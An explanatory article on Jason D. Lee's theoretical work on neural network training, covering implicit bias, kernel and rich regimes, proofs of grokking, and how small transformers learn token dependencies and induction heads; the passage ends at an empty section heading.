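# Jason D. Lee's learning theory of transformers and weak-to-strong generalization

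## Who Jason Lee is, and what his theory of training asks

Jason D. Lee is a machine learning theorist at the University of California, Berkeley. He and his co-authors prove theorems about what function a neural network computes once training ends and how much data it needs to learn that function. Three of their results bear on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend. The first is a proof that a network can memorize its training data and generalize only much later. The second shows how a small transformer (the architecture behind today's language models) recovers the dependency structure of its data. The third is a theory of when a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels outperforms that weaker model. Students and collaborators often lead this work.

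According to his home page, Lee took a bachelor's degree in mathematics at Duke University and a PhD at Stanford under the statisticians Trevor Hastie and Jonathan Taylor, then went to Berkeley as a postdoc with Michael Jordan. He was at the University of Southern California when Du, Lee and colleagues (2018) wrote *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks*. He later held posts at Princeton and Google DeepMind before returning to Berkeley, where he is an associate professor. He also works on reinforcement learning theory and on making language models more efficient. His publication list on ML Anthology, *Lee, Jason D*, includes the papers on MeZO (fine-tuning with forward passes only), Medusa (faster text generation) and BitDelta (storing a fine-tuned model's changes in about one bit per parameter). His alignment work consists of technical papers, and his home page contains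 no statement on AI risk or governance.

### Many settings fit the data

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Gradient descent trains the network by repeatedly making small changes to the parameters that lower the loss, a measure of error on the training data. Large networks often have far more parameters than training examples, so many different parameter settings bring the loss to zero. These settings produce the same outputs on the training data but may produce different outputs on other data. Lee has repeatedly studied which of these settings gradient descent reaches and whether the resulting network generalizes, meaning that it is accurate on data not used in training.

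A model with two parameters and one training example illustrates the difficulty. The model predicts θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, and its only training example has inputs (2, 1) and correct answer 5. Every pair (θ₁, θ₂) with 2θ₁ + θ₂ = 5 fits perfectly, including (2, 1), (2.5, 0) and (0, 5), but on the new input (0, 1) these three pairs predict 1, 0 and 5.

Gradient descent on the squared error, starting from (0, 0), can only move the parameters along the direction (2, 1), because the gradient is always a multiple of the input. With a step size of 0.05, the parameters go to (1, 0.5), then (1.5, 0.75), halving the error each time, and they approach (2, 1). Of all the pairs that fit, this one has the smallest sum of squares. The squared error does not include that preference, which comes from the procedure and its starting point. Theorists use the term "implicit bias" for the tendency of a training procedure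 to pick one kind of solution among the many that fit. That solution can be wrong. If the second input is really irrelevant, the right pair was (2.5, 0), and gradient descent misses it despite fitting the training data perfectly.

Weight decay is a penalty on the size of the parameters, which shrinks them steadily during training. If the same model starts at (0, 5), plain gradient descent leaves the parameters unchanged because the loss is already zero. With a small penalty, the parameters move along the line of near-perfect fits and stop just short of (2, 1). A smaller penalty makes them move more slowly. The proof about memorizing first and generalizing later relies on this kind of slow drift, which continues long after the model has fit the training data.

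### Reaching zero loss at all

In the toy model, gradient descent obviously reaches the bottom. This is much less clear for a real network, because its loss surface has saddle points, where the slope is zero but the loss still falls in some direction. Gradient descent follows the slope, so in principle it could stop at one.

In *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (2016), Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues proved that gradient descent from a random start almost surely does not converge to a saddle point. One of their examples is the function f(x, y) = x²/2 + y⁴/4 − y²/2, which has a saddle at the origin and minima at (0, 1) and (0, −1). A step of size η sends x to (1 − η)x and y to (1 + η)y − ηy³. If y starts at zero, it stays there while x shrinks, and gradient descent converges to the saddle. If y starts at 0.001, it grows by a factor of nearly 1 + η per step while it is small, then levels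 off near 1. Only starting points on the x-axis lead to the saddle, and a random point in the plane has probability zero of lying on that line.

The general proof works the same way for strict saddles, which have at least one direction of strictly downward curvature. Near such a saddle, the starting points from which gradient descent converges to it lie on a surface of lower dimension than the space, so they have zero volume. If the step size is below 1/L, where L bounds how fast the gradient can change, each step is smoothly invertible, and tracing the surface back through any number of steps still gives a set of zero volume. Lee and colleagues could rule out all the saddles at once only if there were countably many. A follow-up by other researchers, *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* (2016), removed that restriction, which excluded even some simple functions.

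An "almost surely" guarantee doesn't limit how long gradient descent takes to escape saddle points. A 2017 sequel by Simon Du, Chi Jin, Lee and others is titled *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* (listed in ML Anthology's *Lee, Jason*). Gradient descent may also end at a bad local minimum, though some problems have none. Rong Ge, Lee and Tengyu Ma showed this in 2016 for matrix completion, the task of filling in the missing entries of a table, and won a best student paper award at the NIPS conference for it. Deep networks needed a different argument from the one used for matrix completion.

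Du and colleagues supplied one for very wide networks by tracking the errors instead of the parameters. If e is the list of the network's errors on its n training examples, one step of gradient descent turns e into roughly (I − ηG)e. Here I is the identity matrix and G is the Gram matrix, whose entry for each pair of training examples is the inner product of the gradients of the network's predictions on those two examples. (In the toy model G is a single number, which is why the error shrank by the same factor at every step.) In a wide enough network, each weight moves so little that G barely changes. The errors then shrink by at least a fixed factor per step, which depends on G's smallest eigenvalue, and the training loss goes to zero.

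For a residual network, one with connections that skip over layers, the proof requires a width on the order of n⁴H², where n is the number of training examples and H is the number of layers. With a million training images, that means more than 10²⁴ units per layer, far more than any real network has. A more serious limitation is that the proof does not require the labels to have any sensible relation to the inputs, so it applies equally to a network fitting pure noise. Zero training loss by itself therefore does not show whether the network has learned something.

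### The kernel regime and the rich regime

What a very wide network learns follows from the fact that its weights hardly move. Write f(θ; x) for the prediction on input x with parameters θ, and θ₀ for the parameters at the start. As long as θ stays close to θ₀, the first-order expansion is accurate:

f(θ; x) ≈ f(θ₀; x) + ∇f(θ₀; x) · (θ − θ₀)

The gradient on the right, taken with respect to the parameters, depends on x but no longer on θ. It acts as a long list of features of x, fixed before training starts, and the network is a linear model on those features. This is called the kernel regime, or lazy training. The kernel is the inner product of two inputs' feature lists, which measures how similar the inputs are, and the matrix G above is the kernel evaluated on the training data. The implicit bias is the same as in the toy model. Among the functions that fit the data, gradient descent converges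 to the one closest to where it started, in a distance defined by the kernel.

In the rich regime, also called feature learning, the parameters move far enough to change the gradient, so the features adapt to the task. *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2020), which Lee co-authored, showed how the scale of the initial parameters determines whether training falls in the kernel or the rich regime. It built on an observation by Lénaïc Chizat and colleagues that increasing this scale pushes a network of any width into the kernel regime.

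Their main model is linear regression with a twist. Each weight βᵢ becomes uᵢ² − vᵢ², every u and v starts at the same value α, and training follows gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the steps become infinitely small. The model can express exactly the same functions as before. Its implicit bias is different, though. With α very large, training finds the fit with the smallest sum of squared weights, and with α very small it finds the fit with the smallest sum of absolute values, which tends to set most weights to zero. In between, the solution minimizes the sum over i of α²q(βᵢ/α²), where

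q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z·arcsinh(z/2)

This function behaves like z²/4 near zero and like |z| log|z| far from it, which explains the two extremes. For the toy problem with inputs (2, 1) and answer 5, the formula gives weights of about (2.04, 0.92) at α = 1, (2.42, 0.15) at α = 0.1 and (2.49, 0.02) at α = 0.01. The data and training error are the same in all three cases, so the smaller starting scale alone brings the weight on the irrelevant second input close to zero.

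This happens because the slope of u² is 2u, so each parameter grows in proportion to its own size. If both start tiny, they grow exponentially, and the one attached to the larger input grows at twice the rate. By the time it is big enough to fit the answer, the other is still close to zero. If both start large, a small relative change is enough to fit the answer, so 2u stays almost constant and the model behaves like ordinary linear regression.

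Woodworth and colleagues found that, in a regression where only r of the d inputs affect the output, the small-α solution generalizes from about r log d examples, while the large-α solution needs about d. With 10,000 inputs, 5 of which affect the output, that is 46 examples versus 10,000, ignoring constants.

Starting with tiny parameters slows training, because the point where all parameters are zero is a saddle and a run that begins near it takes a long time to move away. In the squared model, α has to be exponentially small before the solution closely resembles the sparse one, although with three or more layers a polynomially small α is enough. Woodworth and colleagues suggest using the largest scale that still generalizes, and in their experiments with deep nonlinear networks, the standard initializations were right at the edge of the kernel regime.

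In a model that represents a matrix as a product of two factors of width k, σ√k determines the regime, where σ is the scale of the model's initial output. A wide model can therefore be in the kernel regime even when its initial output is small.

### Learning features that a fixed kernel lacks

Real networks do better than the kernel regime allows. In *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent*, Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi (2022) cite earlier experiments on the image benchmark CIFAR-10 in which the kernel version's test accuracy was more than 20 percent lower than a deep network's. They set out to prove such a gap for a nonlinear network, on a task where one can count the samples needed.

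The inputs are d independent Gaussian numbers, and the target is a polynomial of degree p that depends on only r hidden directions, with r much smaller than d. A method in the kernel regime needs on the order of dᵖ samples because its features are fixed in advance and cannot adapt to the hidden directions. Gradient descent on a two-layer network needs on the order of d²r + d·rᵖ. For d = 1,000, r = 5 and p = 4, ignoring constants, the kernel method needs a trillion samples and gradient descent needs 5.6 million.

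The training procedure is more artificial than the headline suggests. It first subtracts the best constant and linear fit from the labels. Then it takes a single large gradient step on the first layer, with the weight decay set to the inverse of the step size, so that the old random weights cancel exactly and only the gradient remains. Finally, it draws new biases and trains only the output layer. All the feature learning happens in the first-layer step. This step works because the gradient reflects the target's average Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives averaged over the inputs, which is zero in every direction that doesn't affect the target. About d²r samples suffice to find the hidden directions. Fitting a polynomial on them takes another d·rᵖ samples, which Damian and colleagues show can be reduced to rᵖ by using fresh data for the second stage.

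The result depends on the average Hessian covering all r directions, which it does not do for every target. Take the polynomial t⁴ − 6t² + 3, where t is the input's component along one hidden direction. Its second derivative, 12t² − 12, averages to zero over Gaussian inputs, so the average Hessian does not reveal the direction. For families of targets that break the condition, Damian and colleagues derive a lower bound of about the square root of dᵖ samples, even with a single hidden direction. They call the last step of that derivation heuristic because it treats random sampling error as if it were adversarial. ML Anthology lists later papers by Lee and others, from 2024 and 2026, on networks that learn such targets near the information-theoretic limit, the smallest number of samples with which any method could succeed.

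Learned features also carry over to new tasks. A network that has found the r directions on one task can learn a different polynomial of the same directions by retraining only its output layer. This takes about rᵖ samples, 625 in the example above, however large d is. The theory of weak-to-strong generalization starts from a similar situation, where a pretrained model already has useful features and training adds a comparatively simple fit on top of them.

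## Why a network can memorize first and generalize later

Addition modulo 97 takes two whole numbers a and b from 0 to 96 and returns the remainder when a + b is divided by 97. In *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (2023), Lyu, Jin, Lee and colleagues trained a small network on 40 percent of the 9,409 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. The network had one hidden layer of 1,024 units, and they used a learning rate of 0.002 and a weight decay of 0.0001. By about 10⁶ steps, the network got every training pair right but did little better than guessing on the others. At about 10⁷ steps, its test accuracy jumped to 100 percent.

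In grokking, a network reaches perfect training accuracy, and much later its test accuracy suddenly rises. Alethea Power and colleagues described this in 2022, also on modular arithmetic.

Lyu and colleagues then found that multiplying the initial weights by a factor α of up to 100 delayed the jump. Stronger weight decay brought it forward, up to the point where the network could no longer fit its training data. Ziming Liu and colleagues had earlier suggested that networks generalize well only when the overall size of their weights falls in a narrow range, which a network with large initial weights takes a long time to reach. Doubling every weight in this network multiplies all its outputs by four and leaves the predicted answer unchanged, so a network with large weights can represent exactly the same classifiers as one with small weights. The size of the weights must therefore matter because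 of how it affects training.

### Deriving the transition time

The theory covers homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the parameters by c multiplies the output by a fixed power of c:

f(cθ; x) = cᴸ f(θ; x)

For the network above, L = 2. Training starts from αθ̄ and follows gradient flow on the loss plus a small penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖². Here θ̄ is a fixed parameter vector at which the network outputs zero for every input. Without that condition, a large α would produce huge random outputs at the start.

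Weight decay alone would shrink the parameters to αe^(−λt)θ̄ by time t. Call the shrinking factor s = αe^(−λt), and write the actual parameters as s(θ̄ + δ), so that δ measures how far training has changed their direction. Homogeneity and a first-order expansion then give

f(θ; x) = sᴸ f(θ̄ + δ; x) ≈ sᴸ ∇f(θ̄; x) · δ

If s is large, a tiny δ is enough to fit the data, roughly 1/sᴸ ignoring constants and logarithms. The features ∇f(θ̄; x) then barely change, so the network stays in the kernel regime, where it behaves like a linear model on fixed features. Older proofs about this regime required the weights to stay near their starting values. Here the weights shrink enormously, and only their direction stays nearly the same.

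This ends when s reaches about 1. Solving αe^(−λt) = 1 gives the transition time:

t = (1/λ) log α

For α = 100 and λ = 0.001, that time is about 4,600. With L = 2, the required δ is about 1/10,000 at the start and 1/100 halfway through. By time 4,600 it is as large as θ̄, so the expansion fails and the network has to change its features to keep fitting the data. Doubling α adds only about 700 to the time, while halving λ doubles it.

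Lyu and colleagues prove that the transition is sharp, but only relative to the total time. For large enough α, the network is still in the kernel regime at 0.9 times (1/λ) log α and has left it by 1.1 times that value, and the same holds for any other margin around 1. The weights always take 1/λ units of time to shrink by a factor of e, so the transition looks abrupt only because the wait before it is so long.

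The formula also omits a constant that depends on the network and the data. The modulo-97 run used a standard initialization, α = 1, so log α was zero, but it still took 10⁷ steps. At a learning rate of 0.002, that is 20,000 units of time, or 2/λ.

### What the theorems establish

For classification, Lyu and colleagues take labels y of +1 or −1 and the loss e^(−y·f). The margin of an example is y·f(x), which is positive when the network classifies it correctly. Their kernel-regime theorem concerns the time ((1−c)/λ) log α, for any c between 0 and 1. As α grows,

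f(θ(t); x) / Z → ∇f(θ̄; x) · h*

Here h* is the unit vector that separates the training examples with the largest possible margin on the fixed features, assuming those features can separate them. Z is a positive scaling factor, so it doesn't affect which class the network predicts. So just before the transition, the network makes the same predictions as a kernel classifier.

The theorem for the rich regime, in which features change, concerns a different problem:

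minimize ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ f(θ; xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example i

This is the problem of finding the smallest parameters that classify every training example with a margin of at least 1. Lyu and colleagues prove that, as α grows, the direction of the parameters at some time between (1/λ) log α and ((1+c)/λ) log α approaches that of a KKT point of this problem. A KKT point satisfies the first-order conditions for an optimum, which are the constrained version of having zero slope. These conditions guarantee an optimum when the problem is convex, but this one generally isn't, so a KKT point could be much worse than the best solution.

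Neither theorem is about test accuracy. A network groks only if the early solution generalizes badly and the late one generalizes well, which depends on the data. The proofs also require a smooth network, so strictly speaking they don't cover the one in the modulo-97 demonstration, whose activation function has a kink at zero. Similar theorems hold for regression with squared error, where the late problem is to find the smallest parameters that fit the labels exactly.

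### Grokking and misgrokking in a linear classifier

Both solutions have a simple form in the diagonal linear network. This is a linear classifier whose weight on input j is wⱼ = uⱼ² − vⱼ², as in the regression model of Woodworth and colleagues, and every u and v starts at α. Its fixed features are (2x, −2x), so the early solution is the linear classifier with the largest L2 margin, which is the largest worst-case margin among weight vectors whose squared entries sum to 1.

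Late in training, the penalty favors a small total of uⱼ² + vⱼ². For a given wⱼ, uⱼ² + vⱼ² is smallest when either uⱼ or vⱼ is zero, and it then equals |wⱼ|. The best late solution therefore has the largest L1 margin, which is the margin measured after scaling the weights so that their absolute values sum to 1. With a single training example (2, 1) labeled +1, the L2 solution points along (2, 1) and the L1 solution along (1, 0). The theorem only shows that training reaches KKT points, so Lyu and colleagues haven't proved that it finds the L1 solution, though they think existing work on diagonal networks could help prove this.

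Suppose only k of the d inputs determine the label. Upper bounds on the test error show that on the order of kd samples are enough for the L2 solution to generalize, and on the order of k² log d for the L1 solution. For k = 3 and d = 100,000, ignoring constants, that is 300,000 samples versus about 100. These bounds don't prove that the L2 solution fails with fewer samples, but it did fail in an experiment with n = 256 training examples. The network fit them quickly and generalized poorly, then reached 100 percent test accuracy after a sharp transition.

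The late solution can also be the worse one. Lyu and colleagues drew points from a Gaussian distribution, labeled them by which side of a random plane they fell on, and pushed the two classes 25 units apart. The correct classifier here uses many inputs and has a large L2 margin, so the network finds it early in training, whereas the L1 solution tends to use few inputs. With 32 training points, the network first reached 100 percent accuracy on both training and test data. Much later, its test accuracy fell to nearly 50 percent, which is chance. Lyu and colleagues call this "misgrokking".

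The paper's regression example is a 97 by 97 multiplication table with 5 percent of its entries visible. The model represents the table as UUᵀ − VVᵀ, where U and V are square matrices. In the kernel regime, it provably predicts zero for every unseen entry unless it has seen the mirror-image entry. The solution reached later in training favors low-rank matrices, and a multiplication table has rank 1 because every row is a multiple of the same row. Gradient descent fit the visible entries in about 10 steps and generalized after about a million. With α = 10, λ = 0.0001 and a learning rate of 0.1, the formula gives 230,000 steps, about a quarter of the observed number.

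### Is this a proof of grokking?

Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) argue in *To Grok Grokking* that reaching a KKT point doesn't guarantee good generalization. They prove the whole sequence, from memorization to later generalization, for ridge regression (linear regression with weight decay) on fixed features that outnumber the training examples.

In that model, fitting the training data only changes the part of the weight vector in the span of the training examples' features. The rest comes from the random initialization. It doesn't affect training predictions but makes test predictions worse, and only weight decay shrinks it, multiplying it by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay strength. The test error therefore stays high for a number of steps proportional to 1/λ, while the bound on the time needed to fit the training data doesn't depend on λ. In one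 of the paper's settings, with 100 examples, 1,000 features, η = 1 and λ = 0.0001, the lower bound on the time to generalize is about 12,000 steps.

| | Lyu and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Smooth homogeneous networks, including deep ones | Linear regression on fixed features |
| Early training | Reaches the kernel solution | Training error falls below any chosen level |
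| Delay | Kernel solution lasts until just before (1/λ) log α | Test error stays high for at least on the order of 1/(ηλ) steps |
| Outcome | Direction approaches a KKT point just after (1/λ) log α | Test error falls below the chosen level, given enough samples |

Xu and colleagues have proved that grokking can happen in ridge regression, where the features never change, so it can happen for a different reason from the one Lyu and colleagues propose. They list an end-to-end proof of the transition from the kernel regime to the rich regime as an open problem.

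For the matrix example, besides the result about unseen entries, Lyu and colleagues prove that gradient flow from a slightly perturbed start eventually recovers a low-rank matrix with small error, given on the order of d log² d visible entries. Together, these results seem to give memorization, a long delay and then generalization in a model whose features change. They don't include a proof that the recovery happens near (1/λ) log α.

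### Testing the timing

The predicted timing has held up fairly well. Nishiyama and Imaizumi (2025), in *Precise Dynamics of Diagonal Linear Networks*, studied the diagonal model in regression and found a transition at time 2 log(α)/λ. This is the same law, because in their units of time the weights shrink at rate λ/2. Their derivation is heuristic, but the result matches their simulations.

Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, trained networks on addition modulo 23 for 24,000 steps each, using an 84 by 90 grid of learning rates η and weight decays λ. Among the networks that eventually generalized, the step at which test accuracy first reached 10 percent was proportional to 1/(ηλ). Small transformers showed the same scaling even though they aren't homogeneous. Too much weight decay prevented generalization, and in some runs it also prevented the network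 from fitting the training data.

The inverse law fits less well in two sweeps with AdamW, an optimizer that the theory doesn't cover and that adapts the step size for each parameter. In *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026), transformers learning addition and multiplication together took about 98,000 steps to generalize on addition with λ = 0.1 and 16,000 with λ = 0.5, but doubling λ to 1 cut this only to 13,000. In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* (2026), raising λ tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.1, shortened the delay only about fourfold, from 10,100 steps to 2,300. At 0.3 and above, the weights decayed almost to zero and test accuracy stayed at chance.

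Even a perfect match in timing wouldn't show that feature learning causes the delay, since ridge regression has the same 1/(ηλ) scaling, as Pracher and colleagues point out. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (Kim, 2026) derives this scaling exactly for linear models and also finds it in a network trained on modular addition. But Kim notes that the mechanism behind it doesn't explain the abrupt jump in test accuracy or the creation of new features.

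Measuring the features during training gives more direct evidence. Pracher and colleagues tracked the kernel of a network learning addition modulo 97. Periodic patterns suited to the task kept strengthening between steps 3,000 and 20,000, and training accuracy had already leveled off for much of that time.

Pracher and colleagues attribute this to a small error that weight decay leaves behind. In a two-layer network with a fixed kernel, the fraction of the target left unfitted in a given direction is 2λ/(Λ + 2λ), where Λ is the kernel's strength in that direction and λ is the suitably normalized weight decay. With λ = 0.01, this fraction is 0.2 percent in a strong direction with Λ = 10 and 50 percent in a weak one with Λ = 0.02. The leftover error then strengthens the directions that the task needs. They prove the formula for a fixed kernel, but they analyze the kernel's growth one direction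 at a time and use approximations, so the problem that Xu and colleagues posed remains open.

### Grokking without weight decay

The transformers in *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* never generalized within their training budget when weight decay was set to zero. But Lyu and colleagues don't claim that weight decay is necessary. With the usual classification losses, the loss keeps falling as the weights grow, so training never quite stops. Earlier theorems show that the direction of the weights still converges to a KKT point of the same margin problem, but extremely slowly. Lyu and colleagues trained the modulo-97 network without weight decay, and sped up training by raising the learning rate as the loss fell. Test accuracy climbed gradually from about 0 to 100 percent as time went from 10¹⁰⁰ to 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which an ordinary training run would never reach.

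They also describe a faster substitute: adding fresh random noise to the labels at every step. In a diagonal network with a small learning rate η, this noise moves the model from a solution that fits the training data but doesn't generalize to one that does. The move takes on the order of 1/η² steps.

Gning and Dohmatob (2026), in *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, prove that grokking can happen without weight decay or label noise, and on a practical timescale. One input in their model equals the label times a small number ε, so it determines the label perfectly but faintly. The other d inputs are pure noise. The model is f(x) = uv·x₁ + w·z, where x₁ is the useful input and z the noise. The noise weights w quickly fit most of the training labels by exploiting chance correlations. The product uv grows in proportion to its own size and to ε, so it takes much longer to matter.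 With n training examples and d < n, the delay is a multiple of

1 / (2ε(1 − d/n))

For n = 400, d = 360 and ε = 0.01, this is 500. If εuv starts at 0.01, reaching 95 percent test accuracy takes about 3,100 units of time.

Weight decay lengthens the delay in Gning and Dohmatob's model, the opposite of what Lyu and colleagues found. With λ = 0.001 in this example, the model never reaches 95 percent. The effects differ because the networks that Lyu and colleagues study can fit every label without useful features, after which little besides weight decay changes them. Gning and Dohmatob's model can't fit the labels exactly using noise alone when it has fewer noise inputs than examples, so some error remains and keeps strengthening the useful input. If there are more noise inputs than examples, that error disappears and the model doesn't generalize.

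## How a transformer finds which tokens depend on which

A language model reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Only some earlier tokens matter for that prediction, and the training data doesn't mark which. In *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024) proved that a small transformer trained by gradient descent on artificial data can learn these dependencies. "Causal structure" in their title means only which earlier position each token's probabilities depend on, not the effects of interventions studied in causal inference.

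### Attention and induction heads

A transformer keeps a vector for every position in the sequence, which at first encodes only the position and its token. An attention head moves information between positions. For position i, it computes a score for every position up to and including i. Softmax turns these scores into positive weights that sum to 1 by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so a position whose score is well above the others gets almost all the weight. The head then takes the weighted average of those positions' vectors and adds a linear transformation of it to the vector at i. Position i "attends to" the positions with large weights.

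An induction head is an attention circuit that finds earlier occurrences of the current token and predicts from what followed them. In the sequence A B C A B, the current token is B, and C followed the earlier B, so the head predicts C. The circuit needs two layers. In the first, every position copies the token just before it, so the position of C also carries a B. In the second, the last position attends to positions whose copied token matches its own, and retrieves C.

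In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form abruptly in language models, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, and that the models' ability to use their context improves sharply at the same time, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research. Researchers understand fairly well how the heads work, but when and why they form on natural text is still unclear, according to *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025). The theorem by Nichani and colleagues explains part of why they form, in a simpler setting.

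### The hidden-graph task

Their task has a fixed hidden graph in which each position has at most one parent, always an earlier position. Every sequence uses the same graph but a new table π of transition probabilities, where π(b | a) is the probability of symbol b at a position whose parent holds symbol a. Positions without a parent, called roots, follow μ, the long-run symbol frequencies that π produces. The last token is instead drawn uniformly at random, and the model must predict the next token, whose parent is that last token.

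A model can therefore learn the graph once and store it in its weights, but it has to estimate π from each new sequence. The two-layer solution generalizes the induction head. In the first layer, each position attends to its parent and copies the parent's token. In the second, the last position attends equally to every position whose parent token matches the last token, and averages the tokens at those positions.

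Take the sequence C A B A C A B A, with two possible graphs:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | C | A | B | A | C | A | B | A |
| Parent's token if the parent is one step back | – | C | A | B | A | C | A | – |
| Parent's token if the parent is two steps back | – | – | C | A | B | A | C | – |

The last token is A. If parents are one step back, positions 3, 5 and 7 have an A as parent, and they hold B, C and B. The model predicts B with probability 2/3 and C with probability 1/3, as an induction head would. If parents are two steps back, positions 4 and 6 have an A as parent, and both hold A, so the model predicts A with certainty. The prediction therefore depends on the first layer having the right graph.

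### Why the gradient favors the parent

At the start of training, each position in the first layer attends equally to itself and to every earlier position. The second layer gives slightly more weight to matching tokens. The initial prediction is therefore close to the overall symbol frequencies in the sequence.

Suppose a training step raises position i's attention to position j. Whenever the token at j equals the last token, the second layer now gives the token at i a little more weight. This improves the prediction if the token at i is a likely successor of the token at j. In a long sequence, the resulting signal for attending from i to j is approximately

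g(i, j) = E[π(sᵢ | sⱼ) / μ(sᵢ)] − 1

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the tokens at the two positions, and E is the average over tables and sequences. The ratio exceeds 1 when sᵢ is more common after sⱼ than overall.

If j is the parent of i, this signal equals the chi-squared mutual information between the two tokens, a standard measure of dependence. For two variables with joint probabilities P(a, b), this measure is the sum over all a and b of (P(a, b) − P(a)P(b))² / (P(a)P(b)). It is zero when the variables are independent.

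Nichani and colleagues show that for any other earlier position j, the signal is at most the average of token i's mutual information with its parent and its mutual information with token j. Given π, position j is connected to i only through i's parent. Information cannot grow as it passes through an intermediate variable (the data processing inequality), so token j carries less information about token i than the parent does. The average is therefore below token i's mutual information with its parent, and the parent has the largest signal.

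For example, in one chain with two symbols, each token repeats the previous one with probability (1 + ρ)/2. Each sequence has ρ = 0.6 or ρ = −0.6 with equal probability, so its tokens repeat either 80 or 20 percent of the time. The signal k steps back is the average of ρ^(k+1) over the two values of ρ.

| Position attended to | Signal if ρ is +0.6 or −0.6 | Signal if ρ is always +0.6 |
|---|---|---|
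| Own position | 0 | 0.6 |
| One step back (the parent) | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Two steps back | 0 | 0.22 |
| Three steps back | 0.13 | 0.13 |

When ρ takes both signs, the parent clearly has the strongest signal. If ρ is always +0.6, the token's own position has the strongest signal, and the first layer learns to copy the token itself. The data processing inequality can't rule this out, because nothing carries more information about a token than the token itself. Nichani and colleagues therefore assume that the transition table, averaged over sequences, is uniform, which makes the signal at the token's own position exactly zero. Natural text violates this assumption. In almost any English document, "the" follows "of" far more often than it would by chance.

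Softmax normalizes the attention weights across positions, so each score changes in proportion to its current weight times the amount by which its signal exceeds the weighted average. At the fourth position of the two-symbol chain, all four weights start at 0.25 and the average signal is 0.12. The parent's score rises quickly, the score three steps back barely rises, and the other two fall. As attention shifts to the parent, the average climbs past 0.13, and from then on every score except the parent's falls. Roots have a signal of zero everywhere, so their attention stays spread out.

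In 1968, Chow and Liu published a method for recovering tree-shaped dependencies. In a special case of this method, each position's parent is the earlier position that has the highest mutual information with it. Gradient descent ends up following the same rule, although the loss only measures how well the model predicts the next token.

### What the theorem guarantees

Write S for the number of symbols and T for the sequence length, and suppose every transition probability exceeds γ/S. Nichani and colleagues prove that, for long enough sequences, each non-root position ends up giving its parent a weight of at least 1 minus a term of order 1/T. The loss exceeds the lowest possible value by at most a constant times

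log T / (T_eff)^(cγ)

The constant depends on S and γ, and c is fixed but unspecified, so the theorem gives no usable error bound for a particular T. T_eff is T divided by the largest number of leaves (positions with no children) in any tree of the graph, so it equals T for a chain. If one token is the parent of nearly all the others, T_eff is close to 1 and the theorem guarantees nothing, because such a sequence provides little independent evidence about π.

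The trained model also works on transition tables unlike any in training. If every probability in the table is at least γ/S, then with probability at least 0.99 over the sequence, every predicted probability is within the same order of error. But the graph has to stay the same. A model that had learned the one-step graph in the example above would predict incorrectly on two-step data.

The proof covers a much simplified form of training, which fixes most of the weights at zero and trains only two blocks: the one that scores positions against each other in the first layer, and the one that compares tokens in the second. Training finishes the first layer before starting the second. The proof also assumes the exact average loss, as if there were unlimited data, and at most one parent per token.

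The experiments drop some of these restrictions. Nichani and colleagues trained all the weights of two-layer transformers, starting from zero, on sequences of length 20 with 10 symbols. After 2¹⁷ (about 131,000) steps, only the weights used in the theory were large, and the first-layer weights matched the hidden graph. Across 20 random graphs with 3 symbols, attention to the true parent averaged 0.837. A more standard transformer, with ordinary neural network layers between the attention layers, also attended to roughly the right positions.

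*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) further supports holding most of the weights fixed. In the paper's task, training reduces to adjusting 19 numbers, three of which form the induction head. Training only those three produced almost the same behavior and was slightly faster.

### Several parents per token

Nichani and colleagues also describe a solution for tokens with k parents, in which k first-layer heads each copy one parent and the second layer finds positions where all k parents match. Trained transformers found this solution for two and three parents, provided the heads started with slightly different random weights. The proof doesn't extend to this case, because it would have to show how nearly identical heads learn to copy different parents. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025), by Chanakya Ekbote, Lee and others, shows that two-layer transformers can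 represent induction heads for Markov chains of any order, where each token depends on a fixed number of preceding ones. That result doesn't establish whether training finds the necessary weights.

In *Transformers Provably Learn Directed Acyclic Graphs via Kernel-Guided Mutual Information*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) study how transformers learn these dependencies during training. They start from an objective that rewards each head for attending to positions with high mutual information. If a token's mutual information is 0.3 with one parent and 0.1 with the other, every head does best by attending to the first parent, and none attends to the second. They call this head collapse and observed it in their experiments.

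Their remedy gives each head a different target. Let πₗ(b | a) be the probability of b given that the l-th parent is a, averaged over the other parents. Head l then scores a candidate parent j of position i by the average over transition tables of

Σ P(sⱼ = a) πₗ(b | a) log [P(sⱼ = a, sᵢ = b) / (P(sⱼ = a) P(sᵢ = b))]

where the sum runs over all symbols a and b. The score is highest when the actual joint distribution of the two tokens matches the one that πₗ predicts, as it does for the l-th parent. As long as the parents have different tables πₗ, each head's attention provably converges to its own parent in a polynomial number of steps. This guarantee of recovering the graph covers only the logarithmic score above, although a chi-squared version also worked in an experiment.

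The paper's title overstates its theorem. The scores must be estimated before training, and the estimation method that Cheng and colleagues analyze for the chi-squared version needs extra tokens with known parents at the end of each sequence. Given accurate scores, picking the highest one for each head and position gives the same graph without a transformer. In the single-parent proof, by contrast, mutual information emerges from ordinary next-token prediction. Cheng and colleagues don't show how training on prediction divides several parents among the heads.

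### From dependencies to stored facts

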